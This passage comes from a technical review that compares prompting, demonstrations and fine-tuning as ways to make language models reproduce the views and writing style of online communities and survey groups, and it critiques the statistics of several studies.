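| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

When demonstrations were chosen by similarity alone, Republicans preferred the replies written without them, even though the demonstrations reflected their own group's ratings. Poorly chosen examples may therefore be worse than none. When demonstrations were chosen with Spica, all four groups preferred the replies written with them, but the average gain was 0.07 on a five-point scale and wasn't statistically significant. Llama's replies hardly improved.

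Chen, Feng and colleagues credit the more even results to better retrieval, but their comparison also changed the prompt. The similarity version showed only the best-rated reply to each stored question, while this version of Spica showed the best and the worst. Showing the model what the group dislikes might account for the gain. The improvement over the similarity version was significant for one group (p = 0.044), but it would not remain significant after correcting for tests on four groups. The stability scores must also be noisy, because the design guaranteed only two ratings per group for each stored question.

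*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) retrieves summaries of the values of people with matching demographics instead of retrieving questions. It reports better results than earlier methods on six regional datasets.

### Showing how a group divides

Individual statements can push a model too far towards the majority view. Suppose seven of 12 statements oppose a tax and five favour it. Under the latent-view account, the model treats them all as evidence of one shared view. If each statement is three times as likely under the view it supports, the odds for the majority view are 3⁷/3⁵, or 9 to 1. The model would then be 90% confident in a view that only 58% of the statements support.

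Survey data avoid this problem because a demonstration can show what share of the group chose each answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared a prompt that named a group, such as Democrats, with one that also included the five most similar survey questions and the group's true answer shares for each. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on American and international opinion surveys and on a new survey about interest in 235 books.

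The five examples brought the answers significantly closer to the group's for every model except GPT-3.5, and also helped human participants who tried the same task. The examples also reduced stereotyping. When the prompt only named the group, the models gave a simulated Democrat a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book, compared with 33% among real Democrats. Adding the examples narrowed this gap considerably.

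However, the models may have done little more than copy the supplied percentages. Meister and colleagues compare the models with an even split across the options and with assigning 100% to the majority answer, but not with an average of the five supplied distributions. That average would be easy to calculate on the book survey, where every question uses the same four-point scale, and it might do just as well as the models.

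The match also depended on how the researchers read GPT-4's answers. Across both prompts and all three surveys, its average distance from the real shares was 0.229 when it stated percentages and 0.550 when the researchers used its next-word probabilities. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and an even split scored 0.363. A researcher who changed the answer format while adding demonstrations could easily mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

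### How many demonstrations, and whose?

STEER-BENCH always used 12 demonstrations and Meister and colleagues always used five, so neither shows how the match improves as the number grows. Sampling error alone is a reason to use more demonstrations. If 60% of a community opposes a tax and a researcher draws 12 members' statements at random, supporters will outnumber opponents about 16% of the time. The standard error of the share opposed is 14 percentage points with 12 statements and about 3 with 300, the number that He and colleagues retrieved for one of their baselines.

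Adding more statements won't correct a biased selection, though. Upvoted comments overrepresent the majority no matter how many are included. Similarity search can do the same if dissenters discuss the question in different terms, such as policing when the question mentions only tax.

Long prompts also take more computation to process, and some models use information less well when it appears in certain positions in the prompt. Answers in STEER-BENCH had to be shorter than 32 tokens, but posts in Lin and Wei's benchmark average 649 tokens and replies 267, so including 12 posts with one reply each would add about 11,000 tokens to the prompt for every question.

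Short demonstrations written by GPT-4o save space, but they reduce 50 comments to a single answer and so remove most of the disagreement. They also add GPT-4o's interpretation of the community to the prompt, and STEER-BENCH bases its correct answers on the same interpretation. A model can therefore score higher by moving closer to GPT-4o instead of to the subreddit. Replacing the demonstrations with members' own comments, and scoring against members' answers, would show which of these had happened.

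## Fine-tuning on a community's text, and how it compares with prompting

Demonstrations affect a model only while they are in the prompt, so the prompt for every new question must include them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model can answer without any of the community's text in its prompt. What it learns depends on the training objective. Researchers have trained models to imitate members' posts, to reproduce the distribution of a group's survey answers, and to prefer replies like those a community accepts.

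### Training on what members write

The oldest method continues pretraining on raw posts. For a post made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

so the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words that members actually used. In CommunityLM (2022), Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way on tweets from partisan communities, then prompted it to produce opinions about political figures and groups. The method is now mainly of historical interest, since such models struggle with survey questions.

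Instruction tuning uses the same loss but puts a request before the text. In *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, Chu, He and colleagues (2024) applied it to six Twitter communities, from keto dieters to people who promote eating disorders, whose members often retweeted one another. Each training example paired a request such as "What would you tweet?" with a real tweet. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3 for each community on up to 10,000 of its tweets, mixed with 52,000 general examples that preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. For comparison, they gave an untuned Llama-3 a prompt containing 250 of the community's tweets.

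Both versions then wrote tweets on 27 topics. A classifier trained on real tweets matched the tuned model's tweets to the right community more often, with an F1 of 0.53 compared with 0.40 for the prompted model's. An annotator who knew the subject chose the tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 of 300 pairs. The tuned model's tweets were also closer to the real ones for five communities, as measured by distance in meaning. The exception was a community discussing weight-loss drugs, where the distance was 1.99 for the tuned model and 0.90 for the prompted one.

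This is better evidence about style than about views. The annotator's criteria included slang, capitalisation and typical themes. The team also cut each example in the prompt to 20 tokens, which removed part of the style the examples were meant to convey, and the prompt held far fewer tweets than the training set. Most of the real tweets used for scoring were ones the tuned model had trained on, although the team removed near-copies from its output.

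Chu and colleagues then gave the tuned models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. The model tuned on text from the community promoting eating disorders scored 45.0 on concern about weight and shape, while the model for the community opposing them scored 13.3. That order is plausible, but it can't be checked against members' own scores because the team considered screening them impractical and possibly unethical.

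### Training on how members divide

A model trained on posts learns most from the people who post most, whereas survey data can show it how the whole group divides. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models to reproduce each group's answer shares by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_a p_H(a \mid q, g)\, \ln \frac{p_H(a \mid q, g)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, g)},$$

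averaged over questions q and groups g. Here p_H is the share of the group that chose answer a, and p_θ is the model's probability for it. For a given group and question, this equals the cross-entropy loss discussed earlier minus a constant, so it too is lowest when the model reproduces the group's split. Training on the majority answer alone would instead push a 60/40 split towards 100/0.

The training set, SubPOP, has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 demographic and political groups. The team trained adapters for four base models and tested them on about 500 questions from other waves of the same panel. Every training and test prompt named the group. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

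| Model | Label, best wording | Label and five examples | Label, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.174 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.166 | 0.094 |

An even split over the options gives a distance of 0.178, so the label alone barely helped the smaller models. Two samples of real respondents differ by 0.031, which is a practical lower limit. Fine-tuning cut the distance by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 46%, which doesn't follow from these averages. The gains were similar in size on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

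The tuned model also improved for groups it wasn't trained on. For Llama-2-7B, training closed about 47% of the gap between the label prompt and the floor for the 22 groups in the training data, and about 43% for other groups. A random quarter of the training set produced 72% to 78% of the full gain, so adding more data had diminishing returns.

The poor results with five examples are weaker evidence about prompting in general, because the prompt required base models, which had no instruction tuning, to state percentages in JSON format. In the tests by Meister and colleagues, a similar prompt helped most of the models. Larger models benefited less from training. The gap between the label prompt and the tuned model was 0.067 for the smallest Llama and 0.044 for the largest, but the tuned 7B model still beat the prompted 70B model.

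Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method that trains several models on different communities' text and uses another model to combine their outputs. It cut the error in predicting the most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%. But the distance between its predicted distribution of answers and the actual one was 0.285, much worse than predicting an even split. Training on a community's text can therefore improve a model's guess at the majority view while underrepresenting minority views.

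### Training on what members accept

Surveys rarely cover online forums, but forum records show which replies members tolerated or rewarded. Gerard and Volkova (2026) use these records in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* to create preference data without asking anyone to compare replies. Their method, DGRO, assumes that acceptable replies to similar posts lie close together in embedding space.

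For a new post, a program finds the most similar past posts (150 in the validation tests) and the embeddings of the replies they received. It then scores a candidate reply with embedding x by its average closeness to those replies:

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With σ = 1 and two past replies, a candidate at distances 0.5 and 1 from them scores about 0.74, while one at distances 2 and 2.5 scores about 0.09. The program treats the first as preferred, and the pair becomes training data for direct preference optimisation.

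Gerard and Volkova first checked the density score against votes in seven subreddits. It picked the reply members preferred in 57% to 72% of pairs, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on the votes. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, for three eating-disorder communities and a set of Russian-language forums about armed conflict. Three language models judged the results. DGRO won 60% to 66% of comparisons with a model given examples in its prompt, and 54% to 58% of comparisons with a model trained on the same text by ordinary supervised tuning. (For one forum, the paper gives the second result as 58.8% in its text and 53.8% in its table.) The judges agreed with the majority of three human experts on about 78% of a sample.

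The margin over ordinary tuning is small, and the margin over prompting may depend on the model. Pythia-2.8B is a weak test of prompting because small models may use examples poorly, as the smallest model in STEER-BENCH seemed to. Typical replies also get higher density scores. A thoughtful dissent may differ greatly from the usual replies, so this training could encourage caricature, and the win rates would not show this. Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces a community's harmful norms and favours its most active members.

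### A community's name against a tuned model

Unlike these experiments, COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT, by He and colleagues, compares training with the simplest prompt, the name of an online forum. It covers five political subreddits and three about diet. Software sorted the forums' comments into 41 political topics and 148 diet topics. For each topic, GPT-4o received batches of 50 comments per subreddit and wrote three open questions and two multiple-choice questions, with an answer from every subreddit. The open questions became training data and the multiple-choice ones became the test.

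The team trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B and of GPT-3.5 for each subreddit. Each political subreddit had only 234 to 303 open questions, and each diet subreddit had only 870 to 1,032. The team used 85% of these for training. In one version of the experiment, the researchers divided GPT-4o's batches at random, so a topic could appear in both training and testing. In the other, they tested the models only on topics absent from training. Each model answered every test question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

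The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Comments" means an untuned model with 300 relevant comments in its prompt, and "label" means an untuned model told to answer as members of the named subreddit would.

| Test | Model | Comments | Label | Tuned, no label | Tuned, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, shared topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 63.0 |
| Politics, shared topics | GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
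| Politics, new topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| Politics, new topics | GPT-3.5 | 50.1 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
| Diet, shared topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| Diet, shared topics | GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
| Diet, new topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Diet, new topics | GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 62.6 |

Prompting with the community label alone did almost as well as fine-tuning in most rows and slightly better in two. Across the 32 combinations of subreddit, model and test, fine-tuning without a label scored higher in 16, the label alone scored higher in 13, and the two tied in three. Fine-tuning's largest average advantage was 7.6 points, for GPT-3.5 on politics with shared topics. For the same model on new political topics, the label alone was 1.6 points ahead.

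Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each political subreddit's score is based on roughly 24 to 46 questions, which gives it a standard error of 7 to 10 points. The choice of questions also affected scores a great deal. GPT-3.5's score with the label alone rose from 51.2 on the first political test to 64.2 on the second, even though it was not fine-tuned, so the topic split could not have affected what it knew. Likewise, the fall in the fine-tuned Llama's score from 60.2 to 55.5 isn't evidence that training failed on new topics, because the score of the Llama without fine-tuning fell by more.

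He et al. sometimes explain differences that may be noise. Adding the label to the tuned Llama lowered its score for r/Anarcho_Capitalism from 76.7 to 66.7, and they attribute this to a conflict between the new training and older associations with the name. There were about 30 questions, so the drop amounts to three answers. They also suggest that the label did best for r/WeightLossAdvice because such forums may be well represented in the pretraining data. But r/keto had more than twice as many comments, and tuning beat the label there in three of four comparisons.

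### Why the retrieved comments did so badly

With 300 comments in the prompt, Llama scored 21.7%, below the 25% expected from choosing letters at random. A model that answered every question but knew nothing about the community would not usually do worse than chance. He et al. found that many of Llama's replies were text unrelated to the question. If 60% of its valid answers were correct, it gave valid answers to only about 36% of the questions. The score therefore reflects a failure to answer in the required format and is little evidence of whether the comments contained the community's views.

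GPT-3.5 did better with the same prompt, scoring within six points of the label prompt on the first diet test. But the prompt with comments left out the subreddit's name, so no version included both. A fairer test would restrict replies to the four letters and use fewer, better-chosen comments. In STEER-BENCH, the same Llama model did better with 12 short demonstrations than its fine-tuned copies did.

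### The same author for training and test

As in STEER-BENCH, GPT-4o wrote both the test answers and the examples, so a model can score higher by repeating GPT-4o's mistakes about a subreddit. Here that favours the tuned models, which were trained on GPT-4o's answers. The training and test questions came from separate batches, so no training question shared a prompt with a test question, but GPT-4o may still misread a subreddit in the same way every time.

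He et al. acknowledge that using one model for both jobs may inflate the tuned models' scores. The inflation could be large, since human annotators often disagreed with GPT-4o's answers for r/Conservative. An untuned model given only a label doesn't benefit from this, so its near-equal scores understate how well it compares with the tuned models.

### What a prompt can't do in principle

Prompting has theoretical limits, even if a name in the prompt can rival training. Language models are transformers, which process text in layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that sum to 1. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) compares full fine-tuning to both text prompts and prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors before the input at every layer while the model's weights stay fixed.

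Let A_ij be the attention that token i gives to token j of the question, and let α_i be the share of attention that the added prefix takes. The new attention is

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

If a token gives 0.6 of its attention to "card" and 0.3 to "fund", and the prefix takes half of the total, the new values are 0.3 and 0.15. "Card" still gets twice as much attention as "fund". With a prefix of one vector s, the layer's output changes from t_i to

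$$t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i,$$

where W_V is a fixed matrix in the model. The prefix mixes in a vector whose direction doesn't depend on the question. Fine-tuning can change W_V and the attention ratios as well.

Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences with very small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix reached 0% because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. However, when another small model had been pretrained on four tasks with no indication of which one to perform, a prefix could make it perform any of them with at least 90% accuracy.

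A larger model that knew how to sort and how to add one also learned to do both from a prefix, with 93% accuracy. A prefix could not teach it to count how often each digit appeared, and its accuracy on that task was 1%. In a similar model, a LoRA adapter with as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

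The exact result on attention covers a single layer with fixed inputs. A prompt changes the output of the first layer, which can change the attention ratios in the next. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompting is still less flexible than training, but leave open how far this applies to large pretrained models. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefix-tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and the later version replaces "strictly" with "potentially". In a follow-up, the same researchers showed that a transformer with specially chosen weights can approximate any function from one sequence to another when given a suitable prefix.

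Later work supports the existence of limits but doesn't establish how large they are. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that trained prompts can't make a single-layer transformer memorise certain datasets. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes, especially long ones, significantly altered attention in real language models, although the models performed badly. This need not contradict the proof, because a long prefix takes attention away from the question, which changes the overall pattern even if the ratios within one layer stay the same.

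Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every possible task through ordinary text prompts of reasonable length. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. In their analysis, prompts much longer than the task tend to produce the same answer to different questions. This resembles Llama's trouble with a prompt containing 300 comments, but the theorem isn't about Llama, and GPT-3.5 handled the same prompt much better.

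Prompting can reproduce a community's answers only if the model already connects some prompt with those answers. The number of possible prompts is hardly a limit. Forty yes-or-no questions have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sets of answers, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion prompts of just three tokens.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat prompts as evidence for a Bayesian predictor and reach a related conclusion, that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the model's parameters. In the earlier formula for community labels, a prompt can raise the weight of a view that the model already represents. If pretraining gave a view zero weight, no prompt can raise it, because the formula multiplies that weight by the evidence.

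Answering a tax question as r/Conservative is probably closer to selecting a known task than to learning a new one, since any large model's training data includes many arguments against taxes. But a model may need something it has never learned to predict which in-joke members of a small gaming forum will reward.

### Choosing between them

Training has the advantage of drawing on thousands of examples, and it works for communities without a name. Chu and colleagues found their communities in a network of retweets, and no label would have identified them to a model. Training also brought answers closer to real survey distributions on new questions, for new groups and in surveys by another institution. None of the prompts that Suh and colleagues tested came close to that improvement.

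Those who prefer prompting can reply that many of the prompts that did worse than fine-tuning were tested in poor conditions, with truncated tweets, unsuitable answer formats or a very small model. Where the prompt was simple and the model could follow it, as with subreddit names, fine-tuning added little on average. A prompt can also include comments posted the same day, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining to reflect a change of opinion. Prompting works even with models whose owners don't allow fine-tuning. The models in these comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how a fine-tuned model would compare with a prompted flagship model from 2026.

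The evidence favours fine-tuning over prompting for matching a community's distribution of answers or style of writing, but it doesn't show a reliable advantage for predicting the majority view of a well-known subreddit. To choose between the two methods, a researcher can ask the untuned model a few dozen questions for which the members' answers are known, with and without naming the community. If naming it moves the model's answers closer to the members', pretraining probably covered the community well enough for a prompt to be worth trying first.

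The choice between fine-tuning and prompting also depends on the task. A model only has to produce a score to recognise comments that a community values, and in the tests by Goyal and colleagues, a small encoder trained on votes did this better than prompted GPT-4o. Writing in a community's voice requires a model that can generate text, and if that model is fine-tuned, its training needs to include enough general instruction data to keep its other abilities.

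The last consideration is the number of replies. If training costs F dollars, the community's text adds k tokens to each prompt, and a token costs p dollars, the costs are equal after

$$N = \frac{F}{k\,p}$$

replies. Chu and colleagues trained each copy for about three hours on four H100 chips and used prompts with up to 5,000 tokens of tweets (250 × 20). At assumed prices of $3 per chip-hour and $0.50 per million tokens, training costs $36 and the extra text costs a quarter of a cent per reply, so N is 14,400. Training would be cheaper for the 27,000 tweets per community that the team generated. For a survey of 40 questions with 20 replies each, the extra text would cost only $2.

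With the small training sets that He and colleagues used, fine-tuning recovers its cost after far fewer replies. Thirty seconds of LoRA training on one chip costs about 2.5 cents at the same price, and each political subreddit's share of the GPT-4o fee adds about 40 cents. If 300 comments average 50 tokens each, they add 15,000 tokens to a prompt, and training becomes cheaper after only 57 replies. A ten-token community label would take about 85,000 replies to cost as much as that training. These figures leave out staff time, the cost of hosting a tuned model, and discounts for reusing the same prompt text. Prompts full of comments are therefore expensive at scale, but a label costs so little that cost alone is rarely a reason to train a model when the label already works.

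## Fine-tuning with the community's name in the prompt

Training a separate adapter for each of 200 subreddits takes 200 rounds of training. Label-conditioned training can cover them all in one round because every training example includes its community's name in the prompt. Suh and colleagues trained their survey models this way, naming the group in every prompt. The finished model can answer for any of the communities when a user supplies its name, but it may express a community's views only when the name is there.

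### What the label changes in training

A very small model shows why. Suppose its answer to a question about marijuana taxes depends on two kinds of weight:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_c.$$

Here p is the probability of answering yes. Every prompt uses the weight a, but only prompts with the label c use the weight b_c. All the weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5 whether or not the prompt has a label.

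Each training example pushes both a and b_c in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 if the member said yes and 0 if not. Suppose 80% of r/Liberal members and 30% of r/Conservative members say yes, and both forums supply the same number of examples. At first p is 0.5, so the average push is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from r/Liberal and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 from r/Conservative. Each label's weight receives only its own community's pushes, while the shared weight a receives both, which mostly cancel and leave an average push of 0.05.

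The table shows the probability of yes once training has finished.

| Training | Prompt names r/Liberal | Prompt names r/Conservative | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Without labels | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With labels | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Fine-tuning a model on two communities without labels moves every answer to the average of the two, which matches neither community's views. If the training prompts name the community, the model learns a separate answer for each one, but its answer to an unlabelled prompt barely changes. Testing this model without a label would therefore show almost no sign that it had learned anything about either community.

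The pushes cancel only because the communities disagree. If every example came from r/Conservative, a and b_c would receive identical pushes, and each would account for half of the change. The labelled answer would fall to 0.30 and the unlabelled one to 0.40. In a real model, labelled and unlabelled prompts share billions of weights, so researchers have to measure how much training with labels changes the answers to prompts without them.

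### A million preference pairs from 187 subreddits

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested community labels on 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits. The subreddits cover science (71), politics (63), gender and sexuality (37), finance (11) and history (5). Each pair consists of two top-level comments on the same question. One comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still received at least twice as many upvotes. This rule prevents a comment from being preferred only because it had more time to collect upvotes.

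For each domain, the team trained Llama-2-7B with a LoRA adapter in two stages. The supervised stage taught it to write the preferred comments. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used both comments in each pair. One version of the model saw the subreddit's name before every question, and the other never saw it. With the name included, the DPO objective is to minimise

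$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid x, r)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_j \mid x, r)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_k \mid x, r)}{p_{\text{sft}}(y_k \mid x, r)}\right)\right].$$

In this formula, r is the subreddit's name (the label c of earlier formulas), x is the question, y_j is the preferred comment and y_k is the other comment. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. The reference p_sft is the model after the supervised stage, with its weights frozen. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.1, scales the two logarithms.

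Training starts with p_θ equal to p_sft, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training makes y_j ten times as probable as before and y_k half as probable, the difference inside σ becomes 0.1 × (ln 10 + ln 2), or about 0.30, and the loss falls to 0.55.

The label matters when communities disagree. Suppose r/AskALiberal prefers reply A to a question about immigration and r/Conservative prefers reply B. If the prompt doesn't name the community, the two preference pairs push the probability of A in opposite directions, and the model learns little from either. Adding the name lets the model give A a different probability for each community, so it can fit both pairs.

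GPT-4 then compared the models' replies to about 18,500 held-out questions and chose the one that would get more upvotes in the given subreddit. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons that the first-named version won.

| Domain | Label against no label, supervised stage only | Label against no label, after DPO | Random label against right label, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.6 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
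| Science | 50.0 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| History | 55.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 50.4 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Gender | 52.2 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

After the supervised stage alone, the label made little difference outside history. After preference tuning, the labelled model beat the unlabelled one in every domain. Kumar and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning alone doesn't personalise a model. One likely reason is that most words in a comment could appear on any forum, and the supervised loss rewards the model for predicting all of them. Preference tuning with DPO rewards only the contrast between two comments on the same question, so a larger share of what the model learns from it may concern the community's taste.

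The last column shows results for the DPO model with the same weights, but with the true subreddit name replaced by a random one from the same domain. The replies were less successful in all five domains, with the largest drop in politics. This is good evidence that the gain depends on the particular name in the prompt, not just on having a subreddit's name there.

### How far to trust the win rates

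Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4, the judge, the name of the subreddit the replies were for. GPT-4 needs the name to judge which reply suits the subreddit, but its choice then depends on its own associations with the forum. If it associates r/Conservative with approval of Fox News, it will prefer a reply that recommends Fox News, whether or not real members would upvote it. Replies generated with a random subreddit's name in the prompt would lose for the same reason. A wrong name can also pull a reply off topic, for example by bringing string theory into an answer about gardening, and the reply would then lose even if its values didn't conflict with the community's.

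The labelled DPO model's lead also disappears when both DPO models are compared with the supervised model with labels. The labelled DPO model won 58.4% of these comparisons in finance and 64.8% in history, while the unlabelled one won 58.2% and 65.4%. If each model had a single level of quality, as in chess ratings, the two DPO models should have been about even in direct comparisons. Instead, the labelled one won 56.7% and 62.3% of them. The label's advantage may be real but narrow, because GPT-4 may have judged community fit mainly when two replies were otherwise equally good, and fluency or detail when they weren't.

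Human judges also favoured the labelled model. Annotators compared 239 pairs of replies across eight subreddits, with three people judging each pair. They preferred the labelled model's reply in 46.5% of judgements and the unlabelled model's in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for the history subreddits were mixed. The overall gap is only about two standard errors after adjusting for agreement among people who judged the same pair.

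The team recruited annotators who resembled each forum's users, such as women for r/AskWomen, but only 58% of them used the forum at least occasionally. Annotators may also have preferred the labelled model partly because its replies were more fluent. For the unlabelled model, 18.8% of replies were flagged as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% for the labelled model.

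A preliminary experiment avoids these problems because it uses real votes. The team trained reward models to pick the preferred comment in held-out pairs. Adding the subreddit's name raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.5% for gender, from 63.4% to 64.2% for politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% for science. Picking the better comment is a different task from writing one, but the name improved accuracy by only about one percentage point at most on real votes, while GPT-4's choices put the labelled model 10 to 25 points ahead of the unlabelled one.

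The main comparison changes two things at once, because the labelled model had the community's name in both its training and test prompts. Kumar and colleagues say that in early trials, adding the name to the unlabelled models' prompts brought no improvement and sometimes made the text disfluent, but they give no figures.

### When the post already reveals the community

A community label is redundant if the question already identifies the community. A post about a moulting tarantula almost certainly belongs to r/tarantulas, but a post about immigration could come from dozens of political forums. In the latent-view formula, p(v | x, c) is close to p(v | x) when x already implies c.

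Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question alone. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the labelled model beat the baseline from the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true subreddit. The coefficient was −0.0234 (p = 0.004), so the label did help less when the community was easier to guess.

But the effect is small. Assuming natural logarithms, raising the classifier's probability from 1% to 90% adds 4.5 to the predictor and multiplies the odds of a win by e^(−0.0234 × 4.5), or 0.90. A win rate of 57% would fall to about 54%, so redundancy explains little of the variation in when labels help. The team suggests sending questions with an obvious community to a larger general model and keeping the labelled model for the rest, but a difference this small would rarely justify running two systems.

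### One adapter with many labels, or many adapters

*OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) was an early system that combined labels with separate adapters. Its website answered each question from the standpoints of 11 groups, including Germans, conservatives, teenagers and women. The data came from 13 subreddits, such as r/AskAGerman, where anybody may ask a question but only members of the group should answer. Haller and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter per group on Llama 2 13B, using up to 20,000 question-and-answer pairs for each, and included the subreddit's name in the prompt template.

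The team first trained a single model with a different prompt for each group, then found that separate adapters captured the groups more precisely and with less overlap. This is weak evidence for adapters because it relies on reading sample answers, and the adapters also used a larger base model. Most of the adapters were trained with only one subreddit's name, so they could not have learned from the label to tell groups apart.

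Haller and colleagues describe some answers as signs of leakage between groups. For instance, the adapter for women answered a question about gun laws as an Australian. That adapter was trained only on r/AskWomen, where some members are presumably Australian. The answer may accurately represent the forum and still be a poor guide to women in general.

Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, put many labels into one adapter and also questioned whether a subreddit is the right definition of a community. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about urban well-being and divided 301,429 users into communities in five ways:

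- by the subreddit where each user was most active
- by which subreddits users had in common
- by the similarity of users' writing
- by a blend of shared subreddits and similar writing
- by who replied to whom

Each method produced one adapter for IBM's Granite 4.1-3B, trained on the ten largest communities with the community named in the system prompt. Each adapted model then wrote replies to held-out threads.

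The table reports two measures, identifiability and MAUVE. Identifiability is the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier that predicts which of the ten communities a generated reply belongs to. Guessing would score about 0.1. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, and higher is better.

| Definition of a community | Identifiability (F1) | Resemblance to real text (MAUVE) |
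|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Shared subreddits | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Blend | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Replies | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Similar writing | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The two rankings are opposite. Ghaffari and colleagues call this a trade-off between being identifiable and resembling real text. Caricature would produce the same pattern, since text that overuses a forum's common words is easy to identify but unlike what its members write. The subreddit adapter's output was also the most repetitive of the five, with the lowest share of distinct word pairs.

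However, the comparison lacks the classifier's score on the members' real comments. If real comments also scored 0.26, the subreddit adapter would be as distinctive as it should be, while a real score of 0.15 would suggest caricature. The replies may also be identifiable more because of their subject matter than because of the label. The adapters' input included the post and earlier comments, so a reply in a cycling forum would probably mention bicycles whatever name the system prompt contained. Ghaffari and colleagues did not run a test with the label removed or swapped, which would have separated the label's effect from that of the subject matter.

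### Labels in the reward model

A label can also enter training indirectly, through a reward model that scores another model's replies. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a Llama reward model with one billion weights on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits to predict whether a comment's score would be at least 40% of its parent's. One version received only the post, the parent comment and other replies to the same parent. A second version also received the subreddit and the date and time of posting.

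This metadata raised the reward model's AUROC from 0.750 to 0.772 and its F1 from 0.717 to 0.752. Scott and Roberts then used each reward model to tune two small models, Falcon 1B and Pythia 1B, with reinforcement learning. Lower scores are better on the bias, toxicity and sycophancy tests below.

| Model and measure | Before tuning | Reward model without metadata | Reward model with metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
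| Falcon, humour recognition | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon, bias | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Falcon, toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon, sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia, humour recognition | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia, bias | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Pythia, toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| Pythia, sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

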